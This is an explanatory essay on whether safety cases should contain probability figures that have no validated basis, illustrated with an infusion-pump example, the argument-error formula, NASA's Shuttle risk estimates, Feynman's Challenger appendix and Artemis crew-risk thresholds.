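# Safety figures with no validated basis, and whether they are worse than no figure

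## What a safety case is, and the dispute over putting numbers in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, offshore oil platforms, military equipment, cars and some medical devices, and AI developers have recently taken an interest in them. Some include probabilities, such as the chance that a part fails or the engineers' confidence that the whole system is safe. The dispute is over whether to include such a probability when nobody has shown that the method behind it works. Some engineers hold that the number then does harm, because readers trust it just because it is a number. Others reply that leaving it out only hides a judgement that somebody has to make anyway.

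*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA's Langley Research Center, traces the safety case to a British committee of the 1970s, which found that detailed rules had not made workplaces safe. Firms followed the rules without thinking, and the rules took so long to make that many were out of date around the time they came into force. With a safety case, the organisation that creates the risk has to explain why its system is safe. In the usual process, as described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to whoever decides whether to build, buy, license or release the system.

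A small example is the safety case for an infusion pump, a bedside machine that feeds drugs into a patient at a set rate. In its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case when they want to sell a new pump. The manufacturer writes the case, and FDA staff read it to decide whether the pump may go on the market. That depends on whether the pump is as safe and effective as one already sold.

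The manufacturer's top claim, which the whole argument has to support, might be that the pump is acceptably safe for giving painkillers to adults on a hospital ward. Beneath it come subclaims about particular hazards. One hazard on the FDA's list is free flow, where the drug runs into the patient uncontrolled, for example because a valve has broken or somebody has hung the pump too high. A subclaim might be that an automatic clamp stops free flow when it starts, and the evidence might be bench tests of the clamp and an analysis of its software. A reviewer might ask what happens if the sensor that triggers the clamp is dirty. Engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific doubt like this, which undermines a claim if it holds. The FDA allows the argument to be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative, so the manufacturer can put numbers in or leave them out.

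There is little evidence that safety cases of any kind reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Critics have long complained that a safety case can itself give false assurance. So neither side of the dispute over numbers can assume that safety cases without numbers are proven to work.

### Risk figures and confidence figures

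The pump's safety case can contain two kinds of number. A risk figure measures how often a system fails or causes harm, per hour, flight, demand or year, such as "the clamp fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands." (A demand is an occasion when a protective device has to work.) A confidence figure measures how strongly someone believes a claim in the safety case, given the argument and evidence, such as "we are 95 percent confident that the claim about the clamp is true." The confidence figure would change if the assessors ran more tests, even if the clamp stayed the same, because it describes what they know about the clamp.

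A manufacturer can usually be more confident in a weaker claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a real example from the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which has a computer-based system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The original requirement was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that figure. Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody could say clearly how confident the regulators were in it.

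A figure has a validated basis if there is evidence, such as a failure record or a test of past estimates, that the method behind it gives correct answers in similar cases. Without such evidence the figure is unvalidated, even if it is right. At Sizewell the regulators accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000 based on evidence about how the engineers had written and analysed the software. The software was tested extensively under realistic conditions only after the reactor had its licence, and the results supported the figure.

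A risk figure of that size can have quite a simple validated basis. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a device gets through 4,602 demands without a failure, an assessor can claim with 99 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Roughly, this is because a device with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through that many demands only about 1 percent of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 4,602 times is about 0.01). The claim holds only if the testers recognise every failure and the test demands resemble the real ones. If the pump's manufacturer tests the clamp only by raising the pump, while most free flow on the wards comes from broken valves, the 4,602 successes are much weaker evidence.

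Confidence figures are harder to validate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the analogy of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong 1 time in 20. If the past record is a guide to the future, that forecaster can say "sunny tomorrow, and I am 95 percent confident", based on the record of forecasts rather than anything about tomorrow's weather. The pump's assessors would need a similar record of a few hundred earlier claims that they had marked "95 percent", of which about 95 percent had held up in use. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration.

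Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for a method of producing confidence figures. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar figures. Different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system should not produce very different figures. Systems with high figures should later have fewer accidents. Only the last test comes close to validation, since a method that always returned "medium confidence" would pass the first two while measuring nothing. The last test is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety cases confidential.

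### The argument against unvalidated figures

In their report, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence figures and found no strong evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. In a short passage headed "There Is No Alternative", they respond to the obvious objection that somebody has to assess confidence somehow, so we might as well use the existing methods. Their answer also applies to risk figures. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows.

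1. Nobody has shown that the numerical method gives correct answers, and the qualitative method (expert review written up in words, for example) is equally untested. This is an empirical claim about the state of the evidence.
2. Some readers trust an assessment more when it comes as a number. This is an empirical claim about people.
3. The extra trust is unearned, because the numerical method has no better record than the qualitative one. This follows from step 1.
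4. Readers with unearned trust make worse decisions. They approve a pump they would have queried, or drop a test they would have asked for. This is again an empirical claim.
5. The numerical method can therefore be the riskier of the two.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and Graydon and Holloway offer little support for it. They write that readers "might" get a greater impression of trustworthiness, and the only source they cite in the passage is a web page that lists fallacies, under the entry for overprecision. This is more often called false precision, and it means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Elsewhere they quote the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, who worried about decision-makers trusting "superficially plausible nonsense". The worry is sensible, but it is a guess about psychology, and experiments could show that it is wrong, or right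 only for readers who do not know the method.

Step 1 has a weakness, because two methods can be equally untested without being equally good. If the numerical method is in fact better, readers who favour it are partly right, though by luck. The argument also compares a number with words. For the pump, the choice would be between "95 percent confident" and something like "the reviewers found the evidence on the clamp convincing". A number may do better when compared with no assessment at all.

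Another defence of numbers is that calculation is at least systematic, and so more likely to be reproducible. Graydon and Holloway answer that qualitative reviews can also be systematic, and that a systematic method can still be consistently wrong.

### The argument for stating a number anyway

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, name Graydon and Holloway as doubters and disagree with them. They have a stake in the dispute, since the report presents their own method for calculating confidence. In their introduction, they argue that putting a number on confidence can support explicit reasoning, and that decision-makers have to compare alternatives carefully.

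1. Somebody has to decide. If the FDA does nothing about the new pump, patients stay on the old one, which has risks too.
2. The decision rests on some judgement of how likely harm is, whether or not anybody writes it down. This is partly empirical, since people may decide by habit or by following a rule.
3. In words, that judgement is vaguer, because different readers attach different odds to the same phrase. This is an empirical claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the "fair chance" that planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.
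4. A vaguer judgement is harder to compare with others and harder to refute. This is mostly a matter of logic.
5. Leaving the number out therefore keeps the judgement and throws away the means of checking it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public life, says that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts have to extract them from experts' qualitative opinions. It argues that there is no alternative to working with such material when doing nothing is just one more option.

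The pump illustrates step 4. If the manufacturer says that the clamp fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and hospitals report ten failures in the first 2,000, the manufacturer was almost certainly wrong and everyone can see it. If it had said only that failure was "very unlikely", it could keep saying so after those ten failures. Comparison matters because of cost. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels and requires less evidence where a failure would do less damage. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence figures to give engineers a rational basis for deciding how much less. Barrett and colleagues likewise expect such a figure to help a developer judge when it has done enough work.

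Qualitative review can also miss degrees of confidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a defeater in a qualitative assessment either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. A reviewer who is only partly satisfied about the dirty sensor can say so in a comment, but can't record that partial doubt in the structure of the argument.

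The weakness in this reply is that some numbers may be checkable in principle but not in practice. A few thousand tests can cast serious doubt on a claim of 1 in 1,000, but no pump manufacturer could afford enough tests to check a claim of 1 in a billion. A single confidence figure is even harder to check, because "95 percent confident" is compatible with the pump turning out either safe or unsafe. Only a long run of such figures can be right or wrong. The reply therefore works best for figures modest enough to test, which are also the ones that could acquire a validated basis.

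Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers used carelessly can suppress judgement, and cite the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger as an example. In their scheme, engineers calculate confidence only after checking the argument's logic and dealing with the defeaters. People who write safety cases for a living seem unconvinced so far. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found that they preferred qualitative methods, mainly peer review, defeaters and checklists. The interviewers drew the sample from their own professional contacts, so it is only a rough guide to the field.

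Both arguments could be correct. Readers may trust numbers too much, and words may hide the judgement. The choice between them would then depend on which effect is larger in a given setting, which can't be settled by reasoning alone.

### How a sound calculation can still mislead

Very small risk figures have a further problem, separate from how readers respond to them. Suppose the pump's manufacturer calculates the chance of a fatal overdose from free flow. Free flow starts in 1 infusion in 1,000, the clamp fails to stop it 1 time in 1,000, and the alarm that should bring a nurse fails 1 time in 1,000. If the manufacturer treats any free flow that gets past both the clamp and the alarm as fatal, multiplying the three rates gives a risk of 1 in a billion per infusion.

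The multiplication is correct. But it holds only if the clamp and the alarm fail independently, and suppose that both depend on a single sensor which cannot register free flow of this particular drug. Then both fail every time and the risk is 1 in 1,000. This is argument error: the possibility that the model or reasoning that produced a figure is itself wrong. A reader who wants the actual risk has to allow for it:

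overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains such a flaw, the first term is 0.99 × 1 in a billion and the second is 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the manufacturer improved the pump until the calculation gave 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

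The effect depends on how small the stated figure is. With the same 1 percent and the same 1 in 1,000:

| Stated risk | Overall risk | Overall risk as a multiple of stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 2 in 100,000 | about 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 100,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |

The formula is elementary probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued for applying it to safety calculations in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about risks to the whole world. In their example the stated risk is also 1 in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, which brings the total to just over 1 in a million. They based their guess about the chance of a flaw partly on retractions of scientific papers. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that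 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main test case was the particle collider. A safety analysis for the one at Brookhaven, in New York, had put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in just one of them would be far larger than the calculated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed and corrected this. Their corrected bound was lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden a larger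 danger, but nobody knew that during those five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. One physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 1 in 10^40, but the paper concludes that the upper bound on the risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

When the stated risk is 1 in a billion, extra doubt tends to raise it, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt could just as well lower a risk. They also limit their argument to very high stakes, and the pump suggests one reason why. If a pump killed 1 patient in 1,000, the deaths would reveal the fault within the first few thousand infusions, and the manufacturer could recall it. If a collider destroyed the Earth, it would be too late to correct the error.

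Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula for a different purpose. They use "confidence" to mean the probability that the argument is right, so they see the formula as a reason to produce confidence figures, because nobody can correct the risk figure without one. Bishop and colleagues had earlier worked out the most pessimistic version, which assumes that the system is certain to fail if the claim is wrong. If the doubt about a claim is x and the claimed failure probability is y, the overall probability of failure is at most x + y − xy. An assessor who is 99 percent confident that the clamp fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands can then safely count on a failure probability of only about 1 in 100. To count on 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to be slightly more than 99.9 percent confident.

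The pump example is awkward for both sides. Its 1 percent and 1 in 1,000 are also unvalidated figures, made up for the example. They are still useful, because the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 percent, the overall risk would still be about a hundred times the stated one. A reviewer who had only the words "extremely unlikely" could not have made this correction. But the same arithmetic also shows that the original 1 in a billion was a poor guide to the risk to patients.

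### What to ask of a particular figure

A safety figure may come from a failure record, a calculation based on assumed failure rates, or somebody's opinion, and a reader often cannot tell which from the number alone.

The argument against unvalidated figures is about people who rely on them without knowing the method, such as a manager, a regulator or a member of the public who sees the figure in a summary. It applies less to an engineer who produced a rough number and treats it as rough. If nobody acts on a figure, it does little harm or good.

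Whether a safety figure with no validated basis is worse than no figure can depend on what would have replaced it. Graydon and Holloway compare a number with a qualitative assessment, while Bloomfield and Rushby worry that the alternative would be a phrase that everyone reads differently. The alternative might also have been a better number, more testing or a delay.

Checking a safety case in time to affect the decision takes data, access to the data and somebody with a reason to look. The pump meets these conditions fairly well, since FDA reviewers use reports from pumps already on the market to confirm the arguments in a safety case.

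## NASA and the 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle

Before 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. In January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on the 25th Shuttle flight, and all seven people on board died. Bloomfield and Rushby mention Challenger as a case of numbers suppressing judgement. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center blames the opposite mistake, an Apollo-era decision to stop calculating risk. The better reading depends a good deal on where the 1 in 100,000 figure came from.

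### Apollo and the design of the Shuttle

NASA at first calculated the risk of going to the Moon using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of component failures and other events to get the probability of an accident. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021), the calculated chance of a successful landing and return was less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work.

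The 5 percent estimate was also unvalidated, and it was far too low for the missions that flew. Crews set out to land on the Moon seven times and succeeded six times. If the true chance had been 5 percent, the probability of a record that good would have been about 1 in 10 million. Jones argues that fear of the risk, together with a launch-pad fire that killed three astronauts, drove Apollo's engineers to extraordinary care. That may be part of the explanation. NASA concluded instead that such calculations were too pessimistic. Apollo's head of reliability and safety decided that "statistics don't count for anything" and that attention during design was what reduced risk. Because NASA dropped the calculation instead of correcting it, nobody had to find out which inputs were wrong.

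The Shuttle's designers therefore worked without a PRA. Bell and Esch (1989) write in *The Space Shuttle* that, until Challenger, NASA managed risk through design techniques. Engineers listed the ways each part could fail and what would follow. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, who built a PRA for the Shuttle much later, write in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that these qualitative assessments identified many risks but made it difficult to rank them and impossible to add them up. The assessments were not a great safeguard either. If a part's failure could destroy the vehicle, the part went on a "critical items list" and someone had to write down a reason for keeping it. After Challenger, a committee of the National Academies concluded that these written reasons served to justify the existing design, and it saw little effort to design the failures out.

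Jones thinks NASA would have designed the Shuttle differently if it had known the risk. The Shuttle had no crew escape system and no way to abort a launch, and the crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them. NASA had political reasons for these choices. Congress was lukewarm about the Shuttle, so NASA promised it would be cheap and fly often.

NASA could not avoid probabilities altogether, because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium that an accident might scatter. A contractor's study found that solid-fuel rocket boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. According to Jones, NASA responded by making an "engineering judgment" and assuming 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force reviewed the study, complained that these rates had no quantitative justification, and thought the record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then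 did its own analysis and put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

### Feynman's appendix

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), starts with the gap between two estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and management said 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

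Feynman compared this figure with the record of earlier rockets. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Because many of these were early flights of new designs, Feynman put the failure rate for mature rockets at perhaps 1 in 50. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

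NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no people. A 1985 document from the Johnson Space Center, which Feynman quotes, states that because the Shuttle has a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asks whether this means that the probability is close to 1 or that it ought to be. The document then describes a difference in philosophy between the two kinds of programme, "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment", with crewed programmes relying on judgement. Management was therefore quoting a probability for a crewed programme while NASA's own analysts said that such programmes did not work with numerical probabilities. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) reports that even after the accident, NASA's chief engineer put the risk at "10 to the minus 5", or 1 in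 100,000, and said that this was based on engineering judgement.

The officials were partly right, since people do take more care over a rocket with a crew, but Feynman's estimate of about 1 in 100 already allowed for that. Claiming a risk a thousand times lower required evidence that the Shuttle's own flights could not supply. A claim of 1 in 100,000 with 99 percent confidence takes about 460,000 flights without a loss, by the same calculation that gives 4,602 successful demands for a claim of 1 in 1,000. NASA had 24, which supports a claim of roughly 1 in 6. Feynman also asks why management's figure differed so much from the engineers' if it was based on engineering judgement.

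Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause mission failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate and showed his working. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, but it seemed reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine fires for about 500 seconds per mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is one in 500 engine flights. The Shuttle has three engines, though some failures would stay contained in one of them. He concluded that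 nobody could put the risk from unknown problems alone below 1 in 500 per mission, and that known but unsolved problems added to that risk.

His estimate has held up fairly well. In the 2009 PRA, Hamlin and colleagues put the risk of catastrophic engine failure at about 1 in 650 per mission, though NASA had improved the engines by then. The Shuttle flew 135 times and never lost a crew to an engine failure. If the risk had been 2 in 100 throughout, the chance of such a record would have been only about 7 percent. But the record can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 300 from one of 1 in 10,000. Rocketdyne's figure also came from engineers, so the disagreement was not simply between realistic engineers and deluded managers.

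### Numbers with measurements behind them

Some of the numbers that Feynman criticised came from real tests. Challenger was lost because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and the gas had partly eroded them on several earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius. Officials divided that depth by the depth of the erosion and announced "a safety factor of three."

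Both measurements may have been accurate, but Feynman objected that the ratio was not a safety factor. An engineer might design a bridge to hold three times the expected load, to allow for heavier loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has failed, even though it's still standing. The designers had not meant the O-rings to erode at all. The erosion showed that they had misunderstood something, and until they knew what, they had no reason to expect the next flight to erode the ring by the same amount.

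NASA also calculated the erosion with a formula, on the assumption that a jet of hot gas struck the rubber. The formula gave the heat where the jet hit and took the depth of erosion to vary as that heat to the power 0.58, an exponent that came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. After some other numbers were adjusted, the formula matched the observed erosion. Feynman wrote, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" The data points lay as much as a factor of two above and below the fitted line. So where the formula predicted erosion of a third of the radius, two thirds would have been unsurprising, and that uses up most of the "safety factor" before any other uncertainty is counted. The strength of the jet also depended on unpredictable holes in a layer of putty. Gas had blown past rings that were barely eroded, so a ring could fail without the kind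 of damage the formula predicted.

The engines had a similar problem. NASA had adopted a rule from aviation that two samples should each run for twice the time it wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds. People who complained were told that the limit was cautious, because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack and half of that was 1,900. Feynman pointed out that the two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack found at 1,375 seconds could also have formed at any time after the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds.

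These numbers are a better example of false assurance than the 1-in-100,000 figure. Someone could check where they came from and still believe them, because the measurements were genuine but officials misinterpreted them.

### How large the risk was

After the Shuttle had flown for nearly thirty years, NASA analysts used the latest probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate the risk at the time of each earlier flight, modelling the vehicle as it was then and including what the accidents had taught them. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2015) gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives a slightly higher figure, taken from a newspaper's account of an internal NASA study. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found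 that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, so 1 in 10 is a fair summary for that period. Management's estimate of the risk was therefore too low by a factor of about 10,000, and the working engineers' by a factor of about 10.

The losses themselves are less informative. At 1 in 10, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. But the chance of losing exactly one in 25 is about 20 percent whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. At 1 in 100,000, it is about 1 in 4,000. One accident was enough to discredit management's figure, but the case for 1 in 10 over 1 in 100 comes from the model.

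NASA took up PRA again after Challenger. Its estimates for the whole vehicle, most of which Benjamin and colleagues collected, did not improve steadily:

| When | Estimated risk per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A contractor's engineering judgement |
| 1983 | about 1 in 35 | Another contractor, making more use of failure data |
| Before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | NASA management |
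| Just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | A contractor's study |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house PRA, covering part of the vehicle |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | A similar analysis, never published |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRAs after the loss of Columbia |

Officials have disagreed about what the old figure was. In 1996 NASA's director of Shuttle operations told the Los Angeles Times, for *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. NASA's inspector general wrote in 2026 that managers had believed the risk was 1 in 100, which was the working engineers' figure. It is hard to say who is right because there is no calculation to check.

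The PRAs of the 1990s had a method but were still too optimistic. *Space Shuttle Safety Upgrades*, a report by NASA's Office of Inspector General from before the loss of Columbia, put the risk of catastrophic failure during launch at 1 in 556, supposedly down from 1 in 78 in 1986. The estimates in the table are too far apart to justify the third digit of "556". In 2003 Columbia broke up on its way home, killing seven more astronauts, because insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken the heat protection on a wing. According to the retrospective PRA, the risk had risen by about 80 percent in late 1998, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam and more debris began hitting the Shuttle. The full PRAs after 2003 gave a risk roughly three times as high as the 1998 analysis, even though NASA had made the Shuttle safer by then.

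Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (2018), attributed much of this optimism to leaving out human causes of failure. They reviewed more than fifty failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and found that most resulted from human mistakes such as skipped tests and poor checking. A PRA based mainly on component failure rates omits most of these mistakes. They were promoting their own alternative method, but Columbia fits their explanation, since NASA knew about the foam and had underestimated the danger it posed.

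For the 2009 PRA, Hamlin and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The Shuttle's actual record by then was 2 losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, which they say agrees well with their estimate. This is only weak validation, because the model's builders knew about both losses and had included their causes in it. A real test would compare a prediction with losses that happened after it was made. The 2009 version does show one advantage of writing the inputs down, which is that the team could recheck them. They found no support for the probabilities given for a cracked turbine wheel in one of the Shuttle's auxiliary power units. When they substituted values they could defend, the scenario moved into the ten largest risks.

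### A margin for unknown risks

To estimate how much to add to a PRA for the risks it misses, Benjamin and colleagues ran the retrospective model twice for each flight, once with the lessons of Challenger and Columbia and once as if the accidents had never happened. In the second run, booster failure and debris strikes looked as rare as they do after the fixes. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a careful PRA would have found at the time. By the 87th flight, the ratio had fallen to about three.

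They found similar gaps elsewhere. Across 19 families of rocket, about 28 percent of the first five launches failed, against about 7 percent of all launches. Core meltdowns at nuclear plants have been four to ten times as frequent as analysts predicted in the reactor study that made PRA known. From such cases they drew up a guide for new systems:

| Situation | Likely total risk, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Main example |
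|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or cycles, and the risk has levelled off | 1 | Mature Shuttle and other rockets |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | about 2 | Delta rocket |
| New technology, moderate time pressure, cost and schedule level with safety | about 3 | Atlas rocket |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least level with safety | about 5 | Shuttle |
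| Technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety well behind | up to 10 | Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

To use the multiple, an agency divides the highest risk it will accept by that number. If it will accept a risk of 1 in 40 and the multiple is 5, the PRA's estimate has to be 1 in 200 or lower.

This is a sensible improvement, and it gives the correction some basis in past errors. That basis is still thin, because it rests on a handful of programmes and a good deal of judgement about how to measure each one. Most of the early rockets never had a PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the "calculated" risk from the later failure record. Users of the guide must also say whether the organisation puts schedule ahead of safety, and NASA's managers in 1985 are unlikely to have said that it did.

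Applying the margin would not have corrected the 1-in-100,000 figure. Unlike the argument-error formula, the margin simply multiplies the stated risk, and five times 1 in 100,000 is only 1 in 20,000. Benjamin and colleagues therefore limit their guide to full probabilistic risk assessments whose results are in line with those for similar systems.

### Too many numbers or too few

The retrospective work is the best evidence for Jones. If the true risk before Challenger was about 1 in 10, a careful PRA that understated it fivefold would have given about 1 in 50. That is a bad error, but NASA's managers were wrong by a factor of 10,000. Designers who had seen 1 in 50 in the 1970s would plausibly have fought harder for an escape system.

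NASA might not have acted on a realistic estimate. Its administrator had stopped the Apollo PRA because he disliked the answer. When a contractor found a booster failure rate of 1 in 40, NASA replaced it with a figure at least 25 times lower. The estimate of 1 in 35 existed for more than two years before the Challenger accident, and the Shuttle kept flying. Jones argues persuasively that the calculations were informative, but less persuasively that their absence caused the accident. A PRA would probably also have missed the danger from the O-rings, since the fivefold error comes mostly from underestimating the two hazards that later destroyed Shuttles. An escape system might still have helped, because it would be useful in many kinds of accident.

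Bloomfield and Rushby's reading fits the decision to launch better. Officials used the "safety factor of three" and the erosion formula to argue that a damaged seal was acceptable. Before the launch, engineers warned that the weather was much colder than on any earlier flight, but they could not prove that this was dangerous. Jones himself notes that NASA's formal process required quantitative data to cancel a launch, so the engineers' concerns were not enough. NASA thus demanded numbers from the engineers who wanted to stop the launch, although its own estimate of the overall risk rested on judgement.

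Neither Feynman nor Jones shows that the 1 in 100,000 figure played any part in that decision. Feynman complained that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were an airliner, and he suspected that managers used it to reassure the government and protect their funding. This is the kind of harm Graydon and Holloway worry about. But Feynman gives no evidence of what passengers believed. He thought that Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher who died on Challenger, was closer to knowing the true risk than NASA's management was.

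The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones discusses at length, offers another explanation, in which probabilities hardly matter. She concluded that managers had followed the rules. Each flight that came back with eroded seals made erosion seem more normal, until managers classed it as an acceptable risk under the standard procedure. Something similar happened with the foam before the Columbia accident, although NASA had probabilistic risk assessments by then.

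Jones has the better case on the 1-in-100,000 figure. It was a judgement expressed as a probability, and the people who stood by it had set aside the failure data. A rule against unvalidated figures would have kept it out of NASA's documents, but it would also have kept out the contractor's 1 in 35 and the engineers' 1 in 100, which were also unvalidated but far closer to the truth. NASA would have been left with phrases about an "extremely high degree of mission success", which were already in use.

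### Crew risk for the Artemis missions

NASA now sets a threshold, the highest probability of losing the crew that it will accept. The Inspector General's report IG-26-004, published in March 2026, covers the landers for Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives the report's thresholds for the first two landings as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. The inspectors put the risk at 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the Shuttle over its lifetime. NASA is now openly accepting a higher risk per mission than Shuttle crews faced on average, rather than claiming a probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0."

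Meeting a safety threshold is reassuring only if the risk estimate is reliable. According to New Space Economy's summary of the Inspector General's report, NASA's current estimates put SpaceX's lander within both limits, but the inspectors warn that early Apollo and Shuttle flights were riskier than the programmes believed. In 2014, NASA's outside safety advisers had asked for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the threshold for the rocket and capsule that Artemis uses. The Inspector General's announcement, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, omits the probabilities and instead describes gaps in testing and the lack of any way to rescue a stranded crew.

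It is easy to mistake a limit on risk for an estimate of it. For example, Wall (2026) wrote in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* that the inspectors had "estimated" a 1-in-30 risk of failure, but 1 in 30 was the limit.

NASA declined to give a risk figure for Artemis II, which was to carry four astronauts around the Moon without landing. Reporters asked for one several times on 12 March 2026, after the review that cleared the mission to fly. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," said Lori Glaze, the acting head of the exploration programme. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said NASA was being careful about probabilities because it had so little data; the rocket had flown only once. He said NASA had worked on estimates of losing the mission or the crew, "but I'm not sure we understand what they mean." One of his reasons was that tiny meteoroids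 and orbital debris are the biggest danger in NASA's models, while both Shuttle losses began with failures during launch. The 2009 Shuttle PRA had the same ranking. The ranking may still be right, since NASA had spent years fixing the causes of those two losses, but it is fair to be uneasy about it.

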